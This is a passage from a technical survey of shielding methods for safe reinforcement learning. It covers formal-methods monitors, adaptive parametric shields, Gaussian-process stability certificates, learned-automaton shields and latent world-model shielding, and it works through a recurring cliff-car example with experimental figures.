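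### Detecting a departure from the model

The oldest of them, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), predates VSRL. It derives two monitors from the same verified model. The controller monitor decides whether an action is allowed. The model monitor, which VSRL leaves out, checks whether the result of the action matches the equations. For example, if the car starts at speed $v$ and accelerates at $a$ for $t$ seconds, its speed should change by $at$ and its position by $vt + at^2/2$.

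Fulton and Platzer call their method justified speculative control. If the last step fitted the model, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. Otherwise, it may choose any action, on the grounds that restrictions from a wrong model are no longer justified. They prove that the agent stays safe if the model is accurate, in which case the model monitor never raises an alarm, but they prove nothing about safety after an alarm.

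The alarm would come too late for the car on the wet road. The car accelerates exactly as the model predicts, so the error appears only after the first half-second of braking, when its speed is 9.5 m/s instead of the predicted 8.5. By then the car needs 15 metres to stop and has only 7.6 left. The algorithm also stops restricting the agent to braking at that point, so a badly trained agent could even accelerate.

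Testing the brakes earlier on an empty road would not help much, because the model monitor checks only the last step and the method does not correct the errors it detects. As soon as the car accelerates again, its motion fits the equations, and the controller monitor goes back to using the same wrong value for the brakes.

Fulton and Platzer tested their method in a simple simulation of cruise control. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The agent trained with their method never crashed, but it followed the car in front at a good distance in only 473 cases and fell too far behind in the other 12,375. The unrestricted agent crashed from 10,492 starting states and followed properly from 72.

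They then made the simulation deviate from the model by shifting the distance between the cars by two units with 5% probability. The restricted agent crashed from three to seven of the starting states, depending on how long it had trained. When they raised the probability to 50%, it crashed from 41 starting states. A variant that rewards the agent for returning to situations the model describes reduced this to 34. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that this repair seems to work for small, intermittent errors but is "not a particularly principled approach".

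### Choosing among several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The algorithm removes any candidate that an observation contradicts, and the agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate.

Suppose the candidates for the cliff car have braking rates of 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, accelerating requires 25.4, 20.4 and 17.35 metres respectively. At 18 metres the agent may not accelerate, because the distance is too short under two of the candidates. But if it has tested its brakes on an empty stretch and measured 5 m/s², only the last candidate is left and the agent may accelerate.

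Fulton and Platzer prove that if the initial set of candidate models contains an accurate one, the algorithm never removes it and the agent never violates the safety requirement. A second version of the algorithm favours actions that distinguish between candidates. Its probability of identifying the accurate model approaches 1, provided that in every state each wrong candidate can be ruled out by an action that is safe under all the candidates.

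The guarantee does not cover the case in which no candidate fits. If the real brakes deliver only 2 m/s², the first use of the brakes rules out all three candidates. The algorithm, as printed, then allows any action that is safe under every remaining model. Since no models remain, it allows every action. The same happens at 4.5 m/s², even though this value lies between two candidates. To avoid this, the designer has to divide the range finely enough for the measurements or add a procedure that estimates the value.

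Fulton and Platzer provide a library of transformations that change the equations, the controller and the proof together, so people do not have to write every candidate individually. One transformation adds a disturbance to the motion, and another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A further procedure needs no initial model. It fits linear differential equations to data from earlier runs, then constructs a controller and a safety proof for them. People still supply the safety requirement and the general form of the equations.

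In another cruise-control simulation, the researchers multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown factor that could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent with several models had no violations. Compared with justified speculative control, it had 204 fewer crashes and a higher total reward. The test favoured this agent because the designers knew which part of the model was uncertain and had included suitable candidate models.

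### Proving safety for unknown values

A finite set of models cannot easily represent a quantity that can take any value, especially one that varies from place to place. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) leave such quantities as symbols in the equations and prove safety for all the values they may have. The shield uses bounds on the unknown quantities and tightens them as measurements arrive.

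One example is a train whose actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline{\theta}$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\overline{\varphi}$, full braking ($u = -B$) decelerates the train at a rate of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi}$, and the shield uses this guaranteed value. The proof must also show that tightening the bounds never turns a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one.

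If the cliff car has $\varphi = 0$ and $\theta$ is known only to lie between 0.6 and 1, a braking command of 5 m/s² guarantees only 3 m/s² of braking, and the car needs 25.4 metres of road ahead to accelerate safely. If measurements raise the lower bound on $\theta$ to 0.9, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.5 m/s² and the required distance falls to 18.7 metres, without anyone having to write or prove a new model.

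The unknown can also be a function, such as the effect $f(x)$ of a track's slope on a train at position $x$. People then have to state how large $f$ can be and by how much it can change per metre, written $k$. Suppose the train has taken measurements $\omega_i$ at positions $x_i$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1,

$$f(x) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k|x-x_i|\big) + \sigma z_\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

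holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Here $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging more measurements reduces the second term, but including distant ones increases the first. A rough track with precise sensors calls for a few recent measurements, and a smooth track with noisy sensors calls for many.

The agent can learn how to choose the weights, because a poor choice loosens the bound without invalidating it. But it must choose them without seeing the measured values, and the shield uses each measurement in only one control step. Otherwise the agent could keep the measurements that happen to indicate a gentle slope and discard the rest.

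Every such estimate has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, which the shield deducts from a fixed safety budget. When the budget runs out, the shield continues with its existing bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that each estimate is sound if a set of automatically generated formulas is valid. By their main theorem, an entire run is then safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget, provided it starts in a safe state with correct bounds.

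The theorem requires a compatible environment, meaning that the motion follows the stated form of the equations, the unknowns stay within the stated limits, and the noise has the stated distribution. If a train's brakes fade as they heat up, no constant $\theta$ describes them, and the guarantee fails. The shielding algorithm has no check for this and keeps tightening its bounds on $\theta$ as if it were constant. It therefore gives less warning than justified speculative control, which compares each step with its model.

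Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated case studies, one of them in two versions. The table gives the average return after training. "Fixed shield" means that the shield keeps its initial bounds:

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a single hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
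| Train on varied, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one. In the bridge task, the robot does not know where the only safe river crossing is. It could never cross with a fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The simulations were compatible with the shields, so the experiments confirm the theorem's conclusion but do not test its conditions.

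All three repairs assume that positions and speeds are known and deal only with errors in the equations. Fulton and colleagues made an early attempt to combine such a repair with a camera. Their prototype, FOSSIL, finds objects by comparing parts of the image with stored pictures, and checks actions with hand-written equations. In a modified version, FOSSIL⁺, they told the agent which actions it had but left it to learn their effects. They report that the resulting constraints were far better than those based on prior assumptions about the motion, but describe the experiments as exploratory.

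## Models learned with guarantees when the state has few dimensions

Fulton and Platzer's method chooses among candidate models, and Feng and colleagues' method tightens the bounds on unknown values, but people still decide the form of the equations. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) lets the agent learn whatever the written equations miss, and proves that it stays safe while learning. The method requires that the agent know its state exactly and that the state contain only a few numbers.

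### Error bars on the motion

For a state $x$ and an action $u$, Berkenkamp and colleagues write the next state as

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t,u_t) + g(x_t,u_t).$$

People supply $h$, which can be crude. The agent learns its error $g$ with a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function at a new point from measurements at other points. A formula called the kernel determines how quickly a measurement's influence fades with distance. Each prediction $\mu$ comes with a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near the measurements and grows away from them.

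Suppose the cliff car's braking rate depends on its speed in an unknown way, and the designer picks a bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 10 m/s. After one exact measurement at 10 m/s, the standard deviation of the predicted braking rate at 11 m/s falls to 10% of its original value. At 20 m/s it falls only to 80%, and at 30 m/s it hardly changes. So the car learns something about speeds it has never tried if they are close to one it has measured.

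For the proof, the true dynamics must lie within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction for all states and actions at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A sufficient choice after $n$ measurements is

$$\beta_n = B + 4s\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $s$ describes the measurement noise, $\gamma_n$ measures how much the data can reveal about $g$, and $B$ limits how large and how irregular $g$ can be. Someone has to choose $B$ in advance, and the data cannot confirm that it is large enough, because $g$ could always exceed this limit with a spike between two measurements.

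### Checking a region on a grid

Error bars cover only a single step, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lyapunov function $v$ to show that the system stays under control indefinitely. This function is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If every state with $v(x) \le c$, other than the target, leads to a state with a lower $v$, the system never leaves this set of states and eventually settles at the target. Control engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

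The agent knows the next state only approximately, so it works with an upper bound on the next value of $v$:

$$\bar v_n(x,u) = v(\mu_n(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u).$$

$L_v$ is a Lipschitz constant, the most that $v$ can change per unit of change in the state. $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the corresponding constants for the dynamics and the policy. No program can test infinitely many states one by one, so the algorithm tests the points of a grid and adds a margin for the states in between. If no state is further than $\tau$ from a grid point, it is enough that every grid point in the region satisfies

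$$\bar v_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L\tau, \qquad L = L_vL_f(L_\pi+1) + L_v.$$

Moving from a grid point to a state at distance $\tau$ changes the policy's action by at most $L_\pi\tau$ and the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The first term of $L$ accounts for the resulting change in $v$ at the next state, and the second accounts for the change in $v$ at the current state.

Suppose the cliff car creeps towards a mark short of the edge, slowly enough that we can ignore its speed. Let $v$ be the distance to the mark, and suppose each step covers a fifth of that distance. From 1 metre away, the model predicts that the next distance will be 0.8 metres, with an error of at most 0.1, so the upper bound is 0.9. With $L_v = L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.2$, $L$ is 2.2. A grid with $\tau$ = 2 cm requires an upper bound below 0.956, so the point passes. With $\tau$ = 5 cm the bound must be below 0.89,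 and the point fails. The designer can fix this with a finer grid, which takes more computing time, or with more measurements, which narrow the error bar.

### A safe region that grows

The agent starts with a policy that is safe in a small region around the target. In each round, the algorithm adjusts the policy and finds the largest $c$ for which all grid points in the region pass. It then tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those whose upper bound keeps the agent inside that region. The new measurement narrows the error bars, so more grid points may pass in the next round. The latest certified policy also serves as the backup policy.

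Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this algorithm never leaves the true region of attraction, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also prove that it eventually explores at least as much as a learner that starts from the same region and knows the dynamics there almost exactly.

They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The hand-written part $h$ was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction, and the starting policy computed from it worked only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The new policy, a small neural network, controlled the pendulum much better than the starting policy, and the pendulum never fell.

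The researchers fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 in this experiment because the theoretical value was too conservative. With that choice, the error bars are likely to hold at each state individually, which is a weaker guarantee than being likely to hold at all states at once. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method also relies on someone manually resetting the system at each time step.

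People chose the pendulum's two state variables, its angle and angular velocity, and supplied a rough model, the smoothness constants and the starting policy. They did not need separate safety labels, because "safe" here means that the pendulum can still return to the target. For the cliff car, someone would have to specify where the edge is.

### Finite models learned from experience

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn the abstraction for a shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues. Their program records every sequence of actions and results as a branching tree, then merges branches that seem to lead to the same state to produce a finite automaton. It computes a shield from this automaton and a written safety requirement, and repeats the process as training goes on.

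Merging lets the shield prevent some failures before they first happen. Suppose the cliff car has tried "accelerate, brake" and "wait", and whatever it did next had the same result after both. The program merges the two histories into one state. If the car later accelerates three times after the first history and falls, the shield blocks that sequence after both histories, even though the car has never tried it after the second.

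With little data, almost any two branches look alike, so a shield built with the standard merging algorithm would block many harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if they share a sufficiently long continuation. They also treat actions with unknown results as safe, because otherwise the agent could never explore. As a result, the shield can guarantee safety only once the automaton covers everything the real system can do. They argue that training achieves this coverage in the limit if the agent eventually tries every permitted action in long enough episodes, but they give no bound on the failures before that.

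They trained 30 agents with each method on seven tasks, and the agents with the learned shield had the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of such episodes fell by a fifth, from 6,996 to 5,623. In a car-racing game it fell by about 77%. The effect on the finished policies was mixed. The share of test episodes completed safely rose from 57% to 100% for a simulated taxi but fell from 80% to 73% in the grid world.

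The racing agent learned from colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers. Its shield received one of only nine combinations of symbols, showing whether the car was on the road, on grass or outside the arena, and whether the road ahead was straight or curved left or right. Waga and colleagues derived these symbols from the colours of certain pixels. Another image task, with a sidewalk and a road, had 48 combinations. The program learned how the symbols follow one another, but people had already decided which ones the shield needed. The researchers also removed hidden randomness from the tasks, for example by fixing the race course, because they used automata in which the same actions by the agent and its environment always have the same result.

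In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues drop this assumption and learn a Markov decision process. Their program merges two branches if a statistical test finds no difference between what follows them, and turns the counts into transition probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, it learns a new model and computes a probabilistic shield similar to that of Jansen and colleagues. The shield looks two steps ahead and blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is below 95% of the safest available action's probability. During training, the shield treats untried actions as harmless, but Tappler and colleagues recommend that the final shield treat them as violations.

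They tested the method in 24 slippery grid worlds with pits. The results depended heavily on the layout:

| Layout | Small worlds | Larger worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag path close to pits | Hardly any difference | Agents with a shield reached the goal sooner; in the two largest worlds, agents without one did not reach it consistently in 30,000 episodes |
| Slippery shortcuts | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference |
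| Walls and pits | Hardly any difference | In the largest world, all 30 agents with a shield succeeded after about 18,000 episodes; agents without one still failed to do so consistently after 30,000 |

People chose the symbols here too, by writing a function that turned the agent's position into the type of ground and a list of neighbouring squares with pits, such as "ground c, pit on the right". The shield was most useful where the model learned from these descriptions was much smaller than the full map. In the smallest worlds with walls, the learned model had more states than the map had squares, because squares with the same description can lead to different places and the model needs separate states for them, depending on the agent's history.

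The agents spent their first 1,000 episodes without an effective shield, and in the zigzag worlds they at first fell into pits almost every time. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has to experience some violations to learn what is dangerous. The pendulum experiment avoided such violations because it had a safe starting policy and a smoothness assumption. Under that assumption, a measurement at one angle limits the possible outcomes at a slightly larger angle. No such rule connects "pit on the right" with "pit below", so an automata learner cannot predict from safe experience alone what an untried action will do.

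### The arithmetic of dimension

With 100 grid points for each number in the state, the size of the grid grows as follows. The last column assumes a computer that checks a million points per second:

| State | Numbers | Grid points | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | $10^4$ | 0.01 seconds |
| Position and velocity in three dimensions | 6 | $10^{12}$ | About 12 days |
| Simulated hopping robot | 11 | $10^{22}$ | About 300 million years |
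| Colour image of 64 by 64 pixels | 12,288 | $10^{24,576}$ | Hopeless |

If each number in the image takes one of 256 values, there are $256^{12,288}$ possible images, or about $10^{29,592}$. Even a grid with two points per number would have about $10^{3,699}$ points.

The check by Berkenkamp and colleagues scales slightly worse than the table suggests. It measures the distance $\tau$ by adding up the differences in all dimensions, so keeping the same $\tau$ in more dimensions requires a finer grid. If 100 points per dimension are enough for two dimensions, six dimensions need 300 each, or about $7 \times 10^{14}$ points in total. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that their method suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" and suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary.

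A grid takes a lot of computation even when the dynamics don't have to be learned. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) divide the state space into cells and run a given simulator from several points in each to see which cells the system can reach. Their method needs no smoothness constants, but they acknowledge that it can't give hard guarantees, since a state between the sampled points may behave differently.

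### How far the guarantees reach in 2026

Recent methods that check a certificate over a whole region are still hard to scale beyond a few dimensions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents neural networks that certify systems with random disturbances. They worked for one family of test systems in up to five dimensions, while an earlier method failed at three. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a faster check that runs on graphics processors and subdivides the state space only where needed, but the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of dimensions.

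Special structure in a system can greatly reduce the number of simulator runs needed. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which a state that starts higher than another in every quantity stays higher. The cliff car is an example, because under the same braking, a car that starts closer to the edge and faster remains closer and faster. In such systems, if the worst corner of a grid cell is safe, so is the rest of the cell. Under certain conditions on the cells, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Many systems lack this property, including a hanging pendulum, which soon swings further to the left if it starts further to the right.

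*SCORE* (2026) reports a certificate for a system with 500 dimensions, the most of any result here. On the same test, competing methods based on logical solvers failed beyond two dimensions, and an algebraic method stopped at 20. *SCORE* estimates the worst case statistically from samples, so its certificate is not absolutely certain. The test system was also linear and stable by construction, so standard linear algebra can establish its stability directly. The result is therefore better evidence about how much computation the method needs than about how well it handles difficult dynamics.

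Other researchers predict only from the agent's present state instead of checking a whole region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that people supply a backup policy and a region in which it is safe forever. Before each action, the shield uses a learned Gaussian process to predict what happens if the agent acts once and the backup policy then takes over. The prediction is a set of likely states that widens with every step. The shield allows the action only if this set stays within the safety limits and ends inside the supplied region.

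Each check has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over a run. If the chance is 0.01% per step, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of being safe, provided that the error bars are sound and the clouds keep roughly the assumed shape. In ten simulated tasks, no violations occurred in the final tests, but some occurred early in training, before the error bars were reliable.

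In the highest-dimensional of these tasks, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot earned the full reward for not falling because the backup policy was always in control. Goodall attributes the constant overriding to the limits of the backup policy and its small safe region. The researchers had derived that policy from the simulator's own dynamics, so the perfect safety score provides little evidence about the learned model.

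The computation needed for exact prediction with a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as much computation. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) offers a faster approximation that keeps error bounds for safe exploration. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process and acts safely under all of them. The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics, which can be a very large number. Far fewer were enough in the paper's experiments, but using a smaller sample gives up the formal guarantee.

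### Why the count does not rule out images

Almost all of the $10^{29,592}$ possible images are noise that no camera will ever record. If the cliff car's view depends only on 1,000 distinguishable distances, 100 levels of light and 10 densities of fog, its camera can record only a million different images. An encoder that recovered the distance from each of them would reduce the problem to a few numbers again. Learned compression relies on real images varying in only a few ways, so the size of the image space does not rule it out.

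Besides having few dimensions, the latent state must contain everything that determines the next state, and the dynamics must be smooth in it, with known smoothness constants. Raw pixels are poorly suited to this assumption because a thin post that moves slightly more than its own width changes as many pixels as one that moves across the whole image. An encoder may produce a smoother representation, but nobody knows its smoothness constants in advance.

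Wendl and colleagues come closest to bridging this gap. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy known to keep the expected cost below a limit $d$. At each step it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast for the rest of the episode, and the agent may act only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

SOOPER lets the agent act only if the cost so far plus the discounted forecast $Q$ of future cost stays within the limit. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. The forecast assumes that the cautious policy acts from the next step on, and it includes a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. If the limit is 25, the cost so far is 15 and the forecast is 8, the agent may act. An additional uncertainty penalty of 3 would raise the total to 26, and the cautious policy would take over. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the limit throughout learning,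 under smoothness assumptions like those of Berkenkamp and colleagues. As in any constrained Markov decision process, the limit applies only to the average cost.

Because SOOPER needs no grid, the researchers could replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks and use their disagreement as the error bar. The proof then holds only if the real dynamics stay within that error bar. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid tyres, the method stayed within the cost limit during training and roughly doubled the starting policy's reward, averaged over five runs. A motion-capture system measured the car's state.

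SOOPER was also tested on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole without leaving a permitted stretch of track. The agent saw three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, again 12,288 numbers. An encoder already trained in a simulation with altered dynamics turned these images into latents, and the agent learned the dynamics of the latents. It kept the cost below the limit and achieved nearly the best possible reward. The proof takes the state as given, so it does not cover an encoder that leaves out information needed for safety.

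## Latent shielding: looking ahead in a learned model

Wendl and colleagues trained their encoder in a simulation. If a simulator of the task exists, a shield can also use it directly as its environment model, so nobody has to write an abstraction. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) took this approach for video games. Latent shielding, introduced later by He and colleagues, replaces the simulator with a world model that the agent learns from its observations.

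### A simulator as the environment model

An Atari 2600 game has a small state, 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, but its rules are hard to extract from the program. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore treat the emulator, a program that imitates the console, as a black box. Their method, bounded prescience shielding, runs the game a few steps ahead, checks what happens and then returns to the present state.

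People still supply the safety labels. The researchers wrote 43 requirements by hand, such as not losing a life or, in the shooting game *Assault*, not overheating the gun. A program checks these requirements using the number of lives, the score or the colours of particular pixels. The pixel checks took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

The researchers first tested seven trained agents without a shield, starting each game in 30 different ways. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and requirement passed from every start, and for 24 requirements no agent did. Every agent overheated the gun in *Assault*, although the agents only had to stop firing in time to prevent this.

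Before each action, the shield looks for a sequence of $H$ actions that leads only through safe states. It picks the agent's highest-ranked action that begins such a sequence. If no such sequence exists, the agent keeps its original choice. With $n$ possible actions per step, there are up to $n^H$ sequences to try. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so there are up to about 1.9 million sequences for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. The search is usually much shorter because the shield tries the agent's own plan first and looks for alternatives only if that plan fails.

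Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield with a horizon of five to two of the agents, DQN and IQN, without retraining them. Both agents then met all the requirements the researchers call shallow, where a violation always results from something the agent did within the last ten frames. But DQN still violated 26 of the 43 requirements from every start, and IQN violated 21, the same numbers as without the shield.

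A short horizon is not enough. For example, one requirement in a bowling game forbids the player to miss all the pins, but the ball misses them hundreds of frames after the throw. Even with only two possible actions per frame, looking 100 frames ahead would mean considering about $10^{30}$ action sequences.

The cliff car has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it accelerates at speed 2 with five free cells ahead, it goes over the edge in the third step, however hard it then brakes. A shield with a horizon of three steps blocks the acceleration. A shield with a horizon of two allows it, and at the next step every action sequence the shield checks ends in a fall.

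The shield also needs the simulator while the agent is acting. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that this usually makes the method too slow for training. There is also no exact simulator for a real car on a real road.

### The recurrent state-space model

He and colleagues built their shield into Dreamer, an existing agent that learns a world model and then trains its policy on imagined sequences. Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. Its latent state combines a deterministic part $h_t$, which serves as a memory, with a stochastic part $z_t$, which the model samples from a learned distribution.

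Five neural networks work on this latent. The last column shows what each could contribute for a cliff car with a camera:

| Network | Formula | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Remembers earlier positions, which reveal the speed, and the previous action |
| Representation model (the encoder) | $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ | Works out where the car is, using the new picture |
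| Transition model | $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | Predicts where the car is without the picture |
| Observation model | $p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Draws the picture that belongs to the latent |
| Reward model | $p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts the reward |

During training, the encoder and the transition model each produce a distribution for $z_t$, but only the encoder uses the current image. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so the transition model learns to predict the encoder's distribution. After training, the model can look ahead without further observations. It samples $\hat z_t$ from the transition model, feeds it to the recurrent model together with an action, and repeats this for as many steps as needed, without having to generate images.

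Hafner and colleagues explain why the latent needs both a deterministic and a stochastic part. A purely deterministic model can predict only one future, which would be wrong for a car whose controls sometimes stick. A purely stochastic model cannot reliably retain information for long, because all of it passes through random draws. In their tests on simulated robots, planning worked well only with both parts.

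They also point out a weakness in the usual training, which compares predictions only one step ahead. A model that was perfect at one step would be perfect at any number of steps, but a network of limited size that does best at one step is generally not the one that does best at many. If a model gets each step right with a probability of 95% and never recovers from an error, it is right about 74% of the time after six steps and 46% after fifteen.

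In He and colleagues' image task, the latent has 230 numbers, compared with 12,288 in the image. In their cliff task, the latent has 24 numbers, although the agent observes only distance and speed. The world model therefore doesn't compress the observation in the cliff task, but it can store the previous action, which the observation leaves out.

### Predicting violations

An ordinary recurrent state-space model predicts rewards but not danger. He and colleagues added one more network, a violation predictor, which estimates from the latent whether a state is unsafe. They train it together with the rest of the world model by minimising

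$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{violation}}.$$

The last term is a weighted cross-entropy. Let $\lambda_t$ be 1 if the environment reported a violation and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat p_t$ be the predicted probability of one. With weight $w$, a standard way to write this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{violation}} = -w\,\lambda_t \ln \hat p_t - (1-\lambda_t)\ln(1-\hat p_t).$$

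He and colleagues set the weight to 3, so the loss penalizes a missed violation three times as heavily as an equally confident false alarm. This makes the predictor overstate the danger. If states that look alike are unsafe with probability $q$, the loss is lowest at $\hat p = 3q/(1+2q)$. A state that is unsafe a quarter of the time therefore gets a prediction of 50%. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bias their safety critic toward overstating danger.

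Someone still has to supply $\lambda_t$. He et al. write the safety requirement in temporal logic, for example that the agent must not be in a red square at any time before the episode ends, and derive from it a function that labels the true state. The function only has to label states that the agent visits, because the predictor supplies the labels for imagined ones. The Atari shield, by comparison, needs a label for every state it simulates. Later methods still need labels. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a general approach to safe control in a latent world model, and its training data include a "safe" or "unsafe" label for every time step.

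A learned world model is easier to inspect than a safety critic, which outputs a single number. If the shield overrides an action, engineers can use the observation model to turn the imagined futures into images and see what triggered the override.

### Counting unsafe futures

The shielding algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the current latent and the action that the agent proposes.
2. It lets the world model run $H$ steps ahead. The agent's own policy chooses all actions after the first, with some random noise added.
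3. It counts this future as unsafe if the violation predictor flags any state in it.
4. It repeats this for $N$ futures and rejects the action if the unsafe share is greater than a threshold $\epsilon$.
5. After a rejection it tests the other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent takes a random action.

He and colleagues call this approximate bounded prescience shielding. The original Atari shield checks whether any safe continuation exists, whereas the latent shield estimates how often the agent would reach an unsafe state if it kept following its usual policy. This takes much less computation because the shield does not explore sequences that the agent is unlikely to choose, so it can look further ahead with the same amount of computation.

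The disadvantage is that the result depends on the policy. If the cliff car accelerates at speed 2 with six free cells ahead, it can still stop, provided it then brakes at every step. Early in training, the policy may not have learned to brake. Most imagined futures then end in a fall, and the shield rejects the acceleration even though it is safe.

The added noise makes this worse. It is meant to include some futures that the agent is less likely to choose. But the listed noise variance is 0.3, which is a standard deviation of about 0.55 on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). With this much noise, the agent often brakes too weakly in the imagined futures. Goodall and Belardinelli write that the noise inflates the estimated risk and makes the agent too cautious.

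With $N = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.15$, three unsafe futures are exactly 15% and the action passes, while four lead to a rejection. If each future is unsafe with probability $r$, the chance that the action passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}\, r^k(1-r)^{20-k}.$$

The list of settings gives only ten futures for the cliff task, although the text mentions 20. With ten, two unsafe futures are enough for a rejection:

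| Imagined risk of the action | Chance of passing, 20 futures | Chance of passing, 10 futures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 91% |
| 10% | 87% | 74% |
| 30% | 11% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |

So the shield lets through about one in nine actions with an imagined risk of 30%, and it rejects about one in eight with an imagined risk of 10%, which is below the threshold. More samples would make both errors rarer, but they would not help if the world model is wrong about the risk.

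The paper is not quite consistent about the rule. Its formula allows an action only if the risk is below the threshold, so three unsafe futures out of 20 would be enough to reject it, and only 3.5% of actions with a 30% risk would pass. The text also describes a threshold for the image task that falls from 0.5 to 0.125 during training, so the shield initially rejects an action only if at least 11 futures are unsafe, and by the end if at least three are.

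The algorithm's last step, which takes a random action, removes the need to write a backup policy but is a poor substitute for one. Near the edge of a cliff, the random action could be full acceleration. A shield with a verified model avoids this problem because some safe action always exists inside the winning region.

### Penalties and a late start

Whenever the shield intervenes or a violation occurs, He and colleagues replace the agent's recorded reward with a negative number. Dreamer's reward model learns to predict this penalty. The policy, which trains on imagined sequences, learns to avoid the actions that lead to it, so the shield should intervene less often over time.

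As printed, the algorithm records the agent's proposed action with the observation that followed the shield's replacement action. The penalty has to go with the proposed action so that the policy learns what to avoid, but the world model needs the action actually taken. If the agent proposes to accelerate and the shield makes the car brake instead, recording "accelerate" means the model learns that accelerating slows the car down. This may only be a notation error.

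Another difficulty arises at the start of training, when the world model is still untrained. If the violation predictor initially labels every state as unsafe, the shield rejects every action the agent chooses, and the agent has little chance to collect the experience that would correct the predictor. An untrained predictor can also label dangerous states as safe, in which case the shield offers no protection but does not interfere with learning.

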